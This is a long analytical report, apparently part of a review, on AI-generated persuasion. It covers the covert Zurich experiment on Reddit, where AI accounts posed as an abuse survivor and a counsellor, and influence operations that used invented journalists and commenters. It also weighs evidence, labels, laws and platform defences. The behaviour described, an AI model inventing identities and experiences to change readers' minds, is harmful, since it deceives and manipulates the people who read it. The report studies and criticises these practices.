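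The Zurich researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The AI's personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the "experts", who had won at least 30 deltas before that year began. This is plausible, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters under controlled conditions.

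But the experts on Reddit didn't have 16 drafts to choose from. A person who wrote 16 replies and posted only the best would probably win more deltas too. How much the AI gained from choosing among drafts depends on how well the judging model could predict what would persuade people, and models seem to be bad at that. Chen and colleagues asked eight models whether each human-written reply would change the poster's view. Their answers matched the posters' real decisions only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

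Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, note that the researchers had no controls for bots and may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that other commenters may have been using AI, in which case the human success rate is partly an AI success rate. Nobody knows how common bots or AI-assisted commenters were.

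Even if the AI's lead is real, it may not hold elsewhere. Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta. A delta can mark a complete change of mind or a small concession, and the researchers didn't check whether any change lasted. People who haven't asked for an argument may be much harder to persuade. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations.

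### What the comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments, which had a median length of 226 words.

Some of the comments were full anecdotes. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one in which the account claimed to be a man whom a 22-year-old woman had abused when he was 15. The comment described how other people had called him lucky and how he saw the events two decades later. It mostly agreed with the post it answered, so it was not a typical attempt to change someone's mind.

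Other accounts used an invented identity without telling much of a story. One wrote "as a Black man" before criticising the Black Lives Matter movement. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen the harm done by pitting men against women.

To measure how common such claims were, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment separately. They gave it written definitions of the labels and told it to copy out the words that justified each label it applied. A comment could have several labels.

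| What the comment contained | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, correction or reframing | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a study or a law | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Appeal to the writer's own experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| A vivid case used to suggest how common something is | 671 | 43.8% |
| First-person claim to an identity, such as survivor or lawyer | 657 | 42.9% |
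| A general conclusion drawn from a few cases | 313 | 20.4% |
| Appeal to formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

None of these categories is the same as an anecdote. A writer can claim an identity without describing any event, and can appeal to experience without claiming an identity. Since 991 comments appealed to experience and only 657 claimed an identity, at least 334 appealed to experience without claiming one. One account that claimed to work in tech appealed to experience but told barely any story, saying it had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

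The comments also usually did not generalise from the experiences they described. The label for generalising from a few cases applied only when a general claim followed the anecdote, such as that things work the same way for everyone. At most 313 of the 991 comments that appealed to experience, just under a third, could have met this definition. The others may have used experience mainly to show that the writer knew the subject.

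The accuracy of the coding varies by label. For reasoning errors such as generalising from a few cases, two human readers checked 400 of the model's decisions and agreed with about 95% of them. This probably overstates the accuracy, because Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same examples to improve the instructions. The readers also marked the model's answers as right or wrong instead of labelling the examples themselves, which may have made them more likely to accept a plausible label.

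For identity claims, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 comments themselves and found no systematic errors. For appeals to experience and outside sources, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on this forum. The figures of 64.7% and 74.8% are therefore less well tested than the figure for generalising from a few cases.

The paper's summary also differs from its table. The summary lists confirmation bias first among the mental shortcuts that the comments used most, but in the table only 24.4% of comments have that label, which ranks it fifth of eight. The most common was the availability heuristic, at 43.8%. According to the discussion section, arguments often relied on striking cases "instead of statistical evidence", but three-quarters of the comments cited an outside source, and only 1.4% were labeled as ignoring known frequencies.

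Human users seem to rely less than the AI accounts on both experience and sources. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier research in which most human-written counterarguments on the forum made no appeal to authority, and those that did used personal experience more often than outside sources. Similarly, only about 31% of the human replies in data from Chen and colleagues appealed to credibility, a category that combines personal experience, expertise and authoritative sources. But different models coded the two sets of comments with different definitions, and nobody has compared AI and human comments from the same discussions.

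### Whether the invented experiences did the persuading

It is tempting to combine the two sets of results. The AI comments won far more deltas than human ones, and most of them appealed to personal experience, so perhaps invented experiences are what changed people's minds. But the comments were just as full of material from outside sources. Since 1,146 comments cited a source and 991 appealed to experience, the number that did both was at least

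1,146 + 991 − 1,532 = 605.

At least 61% of the comments that appealed to experience also cited a source. If such a comment won a delta, the poster may have found the story moving, the facts new or the combination convincing.

The average success rate can't settle this either. Suppose that the 478 comments in the results had the same mix as the archive. If *a* is the success rate of comments that appealed to experience and *b* is the rate of those that didn't, then

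0.647*a* + 0.353*b* = 0.146.

Very different values of *a* and *b* fit this equation.

| Explanation | With experience (*a*) | Without experience (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience explains the AI's whole lead over people | 21% | 3% |
| Experience makes no difference | 15% | 15% |
| Experience cancels the AI's whole lead | 3% | 36% |

The explanation in the last row is far-fetched, but the published figures don't rule it out. Choosing between these explanations would require identifying which comments won deltas and comparing their contents, which Jaidka and Ahmed didn't do. They also couldn't tell which comments belonged to which condition, because the archive doesn't include that information. For example, if the community-aligned model's comments contained more stories than the others, its poor results would count against stories, but they may have contained fewer.

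Linking content to deltas would help only a little. With 478 comments, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine or ten percentage points, such as 18% against 8%. The models also determined which comments mentioned an experience, and those comments may have been mostly on topics such as abuse or immigration, where posters could be unusually easy or hard to persuade whatever the reply said.

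Chen and colleagues' analysis of human replies shows how hard such results are to interpret. They used a model to label each reply's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. By design, half of the replies had won a delta, so a success rate above 50% is better than average. Replies that combined all three appeals succeeded 57% of the time. Replies that relied on credibility alone succeeded 31% of the time, but there were only about a dozen of them, or 0.2% of the data.

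This could mean that a personal story strengthens an argument that already has reasons and evidence. That would fit the finding by Allen and colleagues that stories and statistics work well together. But replies with all three appeals are probably longer, and longer replies do better. The credibility label also covers both personal stories and links to government reports, without separating them.

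The Zurich experiment therefore shows that comments containing invented experiences can succeed with readers who don't know that AI wrote them. It provides almost no evidence about whether those comments would have done worse without the invented experiences. The randomised prompts are still much better evidence on that question, even though the models prompted to tell stories didn't claim any experiences as their own.

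### The ethical dispute

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and then told users on 26 April. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they objected that the accounts had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and used people's posting histories to profile them. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values-based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee.

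According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the system's instructions to the models for profiling users also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent couldn't show what a malicious actor might achieve. In a statement quoted in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), they said that "an unaware setting was necessary". They added that their accounts had posted only 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with about 7,000 daily posts. They also said that a team member had reviewed every comment and that none had argued for anything harmful.

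Other scholars were mostly unconvinced. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had seen. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't debating with bots, and whether the forum can work if they don't. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers had meant well and were right about the danger of AI.

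The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later denied responsibility, saying that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began.

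Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. Within two weeks of the experiment's start, Reddit's systems had caught 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts and hidden their posts from other users. The forum's users never voiced suspicion that AI was writing the comments, according to the extended abstract.

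The researchers first refused to drop the paper, then decided not to publish it, took the draft offline and issued a full apology. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. The Atlantic concluded that probably nobody would ever be able to assess the results fully.

The argument that users had to be unaware supports hiding that AI wrote the comments, but it is a much weaker defence of the invented survivors and counsellors. The researchers could have told the models not to claim personal experience and still tested whether undisclosed AI can change minds. If they had done this in even one of the three conditions, they would have deceived fewer people about abuse and trauma and learned whether the invented experiences made any difference.

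## Invented testimony at scale: what it could add, what has been seen, and what limits it

The Zurich researchers' accounts posted only about a dozen comments a day, but a language model could write thousands. Even if one invented story persuades no better than one fact, a campaigner could use a model to invent dozens of witnesses who seem independent, give each audience a speaker who resembles it, and fill a debate with claims that are hard to check.

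**Production** is how much a campaign writes, **reach** is how many people see it, and **persuasion** is how far it moves those who do. Roughly,

average shift in a population = share of people reached × average shift among them.

Production doesn't appear in this equation. Cheaper writing changes opinion only if it increases one of the two terms on the right.

### Many witnesses, matched speakers and uncheckable claims

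Suppose residents read five stories like Daniel's, posted from five accounts. If each story is twice as likely to appear when a road is dangerous as when it is safe, five independent witnesses multiply the odds of danger by 2⁵, or 32. If one person invented all five, and would have done so whether or not the road was dangerous, the odds shouldn't change. Together, the stories are persuasive mostly because they seem independent.

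Experiments show that people respond to the number of speakers. Harkins and Petty (1981), in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, found that three strong arguments persuaded students more when three people gave one each than when one person gave all three. They proposed that people think harder each time a new speaker appears, which aids persuasion only if the arguments are good. In a 1987 follow-up, the advantage disappeared when students believed the speakers had worked together as a committee.

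This is the best experimental support for the worry about scale, but the speakers gave reasons, not personal stories. A single AI also can't easily reproduce the effect in conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to show that other people agreed, the models were no more persuasive than with the basic prompt. A direct test would give everyone the same information and vary only the number of invented people who appeared to vouch for it.

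The evidence for matching the speaker to the audience is weaker. Putting a child's own name and age into the letters from 2050 gave no advantage over a stranger's letters, and using personal details about posters made little difference on Reddit. But those experiments mostly adapted the message to its reader. Choosing a speaker who shares the reader's job or religion is a different technique, which could work through trust rather than relevance.

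Language models can write as invented speakers, and small models can do so on a user's own computer, where no provider sees what they write. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models reply to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView as eight political characters. One of the four models then rated all the replies, and by its ratings, the assigned character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

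Invented testimony can also make claims that nobody can check. A fact-checker can look up a study of 40 towns, but to disprove Daniel's accident they would have to establish that no such family exists. Kubin and colleagues found that people were less inclined to doubt an opponent's experience than an opponent's facts, which suggests that readers also accept uncheckable stories. No comparison in that research isolated checkability, so this advantage is plausible but has not been tested directly.

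### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The clearest evidence on production comes from DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation. It posed as an American news outlet, and its journalists were all fictional. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything it posted. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named the model.

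Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The comparison leaves out two slow months just before the change. Including them would have made the increase look larger. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a broader range of topics, but their main measure doesn't show this very well. It scores how evenly each article's content was spread over 28 topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Individual articles therefore mixed more topics, but a site can also become broader by publishing articles that each stick to a different one. A separate analysis found more content about guns and crime, even after adjusting for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

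The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site switched to GPT-3 rewrites and ten from after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, one or two unusually strong ones could hide a real difference. The older articles were copies of other outlets' work, so the experiment suggests that GPT-3's rewrites were about as persuasive as the partisan articles they replaced.

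The experiment can't show how many people chose to read DC Weekly, because the researchers gave participants the articles. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. But that was one of a small number of carefully written false stories, and Wack and colleagues think the other articles mainly served as a backdrop for them. AI may therefore have contributed mainly by making the site look like a working newspaper.

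### Invented patients and doctors

Researchers have also tested how readily models produce false health testimony, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one test, Menz and colleagues used a publicly available model to write 102 misleading articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. In another, they generated texts for different groups of readers, with scientific-looking references and testimonials from patients and clinicians who didn't exist.

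Those tests measured only production. On persuasion, the review cites an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged tweets about health. Participants rated false tweets as true more often when GPT-3 had written them than when people had. However, the tweets weren't testimonials, and someone who thinks a tweet is true may not act on it. Loomba and colleagues found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, but that misinformation didn't come from AI.

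There is some evidence for each step between AI cheaply inventing a patient's story and a reader refusing a vaccine, but the evidence for different steps comes from different materials and different readers. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-written health misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to harm to patients.

### False identities in OpenAI's threat reports

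OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of influence operations it has caught using ChatGPT. It rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads but doesn't measure whether it changes minds.

*Operation “High Five”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that posted thousands of short comments praising the president. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) covers campaigns in Africa and Argentina, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) covers two from China. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on the October 2026 cases, and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny,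 2026) gives the ratings for those cases.

| Target and date of report | False identities | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, June 2025 | Ordinary commenters | Most comments got no replies, likes or shares | 2 |
| Africa, February 2026 | A scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | 53 articles online | Low 4 |
| Argentina, February 2026 | Local news pages and commenters | Few reactions, but some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
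| US technology policy, June 2026 | Americans from many backgrounds | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| US–Iran conflict, October 2026 | Seven journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Latin America, October 2026 | The head of a research centre | False claims that drew official denials | 5 |

The campaigns that spread furthest got their material into real news outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper published a column under the name "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the seven invented journalists. The column warned Americans about war with Iran. Another outlet that ran articles from this operation had nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operators produced batches of social media comments, which drew little attention and were rated 2.

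AI's contribution to these successes is uncertain. The Russian campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, and much of its research centre's published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

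Tweets from a Russian content farm best show how little the text alone determines reach. The operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six accounts on X posted six of them. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than whether AI wrote the tweets. Six tweets can't establish this on their own, but a more than 2,600-fold difference in views is hard to attribute to wording.

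Few of these campaigns relied on personal testimony. An invented scholar or journalist claims authority from expertise rather than from having suffered something. The closest cases are in the June 2026 report. One group of operators posed as immigrants, mothers, students and workers in the United States to urge a YouTuber to criticise the country. A network linked to the other group posted false stories about ChatGPT leaking people's data and damaging their lives. Those stories got almost no engagement, and their text didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

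OpenAI isn't a neutral observer of a campaign against itself, and it can see inside an operation only when the operators use its products. Its engagement figures can also overstate genuine engagement. In one operation, OpenAI found two TikTok videos with a combined 25,000 likes, but the network had written many of the comments itself, so some of the likes may have been fake too.

The reports' strongest hint of real influence comes from a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men. It combined human operators with an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Its dating platform displayed AI-written announcements congratulating clients who didn't exist, a simple form of fabricated testimony. OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, although it couldn't verify the scammers' own figures. The scammers found their victims through paid advertisements, and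 nobody has measured what the invented clients added.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in real politics. Unlike voters, participants in a study have agreed to pay attention. In the November 2026 American midterms, one campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

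Applying the earlier equation shows what such a response rate does to a large effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which compared prompts, the best strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points. If every voter who replied had moved that far, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been

0.017 × 10.6 ≈ 0.18 points.

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people, or just under 1%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

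In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also regards attention as the main obstacle. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A model writes its messages for almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only between a quarter and a half. Making the writing even cheaper would barely change the total.

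This argument is stronger for chatbots than for anecdotes. A voter has to agree to talk to a chatbot, but someone scrolling through a forum may read a stranger's story without deciding to engage with politics. Personal stories may be good at catching attention there, but most are short, and short stories had almost no advantage in the pooled health studies.

Tadepalli's evidence from election results is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The advertisements could still have produced a late Republican gain that was smaller than the polls' other errors, and the polls would already have reflected any earlier persuasion. Advertisements with AI-generated pictures are also a poor test of whether AI-written arguments or testimony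 work.

His account of foreign campaigns is out of date too. He points out that OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its first report on such campaigns above 2. By October 2026, it had rated several at 4 and one at 5. The later cases support a narrower version of his argument, since fake commenters still attracted little notice and the successful operations relied on the existing audiences of established outlets.

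### Why covert effects are hard to rule out

Investigators know only about the operations they have caught, which may be the careless ones. The Reddit users who read the Zurich comments never said they suspected that AI had written them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) argues that research also lags behind the newest models, and that ethical rules keep researchers from testing the tactics a dishonest campaign would use. Linch finds the Reddit experiment informative because its models lied freely about who they were.

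Small effects could also escape notice even if researchers knew where to look. Suppose that invented stories reached 5% of a population and moved those readers by two points on a 100-point scale. The average shift would be 0.1 points. With opinions as variable as in the prompt experiments, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that shift would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² / 0.1² ≈ 400,000

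people in each of two groups. No election poll comes close to that precision, yet a shift of that size could matter in an extremely close vote.

But the difficulty of detecting an effect is no evidence that it exists. Small effects could go unnoticed, but large ones are less likely, since a campaign that moved a whole electorate by several points would be harder to miss. Kalla's eight-week test of a secretly persuasive chatbot comes closest to a direct measurement. The shift it found would be about 0.9 points out of 100 if opinions were as spread out as in the drug experiment by Freeman and colleagues. Unlike a stranger's forum post, the chatbot had its users' attention for weeks, but it didn't surround them with dozens of apparent witnesses.

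Linch also gives more weight to the weak signs of influence in the real world than to the laboratory results, and puts current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. On present evidence, that estimate is reasonable for politics, but it may be too low for fraud, where a scammer needs only a few people to respond.

### Labels on AI messages

If readers knew that a machine had written Daniel's story, they would know that the parent didn't exist. A label could therefore be very effective against fabricated testimony, even if it had no effect on how persuasive other messages were.

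Research on policy messages suggests that labeling a message as AI-written does little to change how persuasive it is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate readers thought they were, or whether readers wanted to share them.

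The messages made arguments whose strength doesn't depend on who wrote them, and the AI label described the model as an expert. Neither would be true of a chatbot's story about its son. In the research on stories described earlier, an AI label did reduce absorption and agreement. The two sets of results are compatible, since a label seems to matter more when the message depends on who is speaking.

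In conversation, disclosure might help the persuader. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. People rarely care much about when to exercise, so the result may not extend to abortion or immigration. Still, we can't assume that disclosure protects people from an AI's arguments.

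If honest users label their AI-written stories, an invented story with no label might look more genuine. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one. But that experiment used fact-check warnings, and labels about authorship may not work the same way.

### Laws against false testimony

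The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, comes closest to banning fabricated testimony as such. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling testimonials from customers who don't exist or who never had the experience described, whether a person or a model wrote them. Businesses can also face penalties for buying or spreading fake testimonials about themselves if they knew, or should have known, that the testimonials were false.

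A clinic that invents a grateful patient would break this rule. The rule would not cover the story of Daniel, because it concerns a speed limit and promotes no product, service or business. It also would not cover testimony from an invented refugee or gun owner in an election campaign. Even when a fake testimonial promotes a product, the Commission has to find out who was behind an anonymous account before it can penalise anyone.

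The European Union's AI Act covers politics too, but its transparency duties concern whether AI produced a text, not whether the story in it is true. Article 50 has three provisions that matter here:

- Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that machines can detect.
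- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output. For anonymous testimony, the difficulty of enforcement matters more than the date. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a covert operation abroad has no reason to obey it.

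Machine-readable marks could in principle identify an anonymous post as AI-written without the poster's cooperation, if the marks survived copying and the platform checked for them. But text is easy to alter. OpenAI found that operators were already removing long dashes from ChatGPT's writing to hide its origin. Someone running a model on their own computer may be able to avoid the marks entirely.

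### What providers, platforms and publishers can do

Model providers can refuse requests and ban users. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested six chatbots with requests for false health information. Claude and ChatGPT refused every type of request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. Refusals help against casual users, but a determined user can try another chatbot.

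Operators seem to carry on when a provider turns them away. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it, as part of an effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The marketing company in the Philippines also tried several times to return after OpenAI banned it. Refusals and bans can make a campaign harder to run, and the reports that follow help other companies look for the same accounts, but they can't stop operators from posting invented stories on forums.

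Platforms are better placed to act on an anonymous post because they control the account. The labelling rules that YouTube, TikTok and Meta introduced in 2023 and 2024 cover realistic video, images or audio but not ordinary text, so they don't help much. Rules against networks of fake accounts apply more directly. X appears to have suspended one group of accounts before OpenAI reported on them, and Reddit's systems caught most of the Zurich researchers' original accounts.

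These systems look for signs of coordination, such as accounts created together that share the same posts. They don't judge whether a story is true, so they work better against many false witnesses than against a single one. Olejnik suggests that unusual consistency might also reveal the models, because they kept so steadily to their assigned characters. But a platform using this signal would need to avoid removing real people who hold firm opinions. Removal may also come too late for those who have already read the story, since Musolff and colleagues found that people can't fully disregard a vivid description even when they know it is irrelevant.

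News outlets can take the simpler step of checking who their contributors are. "Manuel Godsin" claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. An editor could have done the same search before publishing him. Such checks would have helped against the most successful campaigns, which found an audience through news outlets, but they don't help against someone posing as an anonymous parent on a forum, who gives no name or degree to look up.
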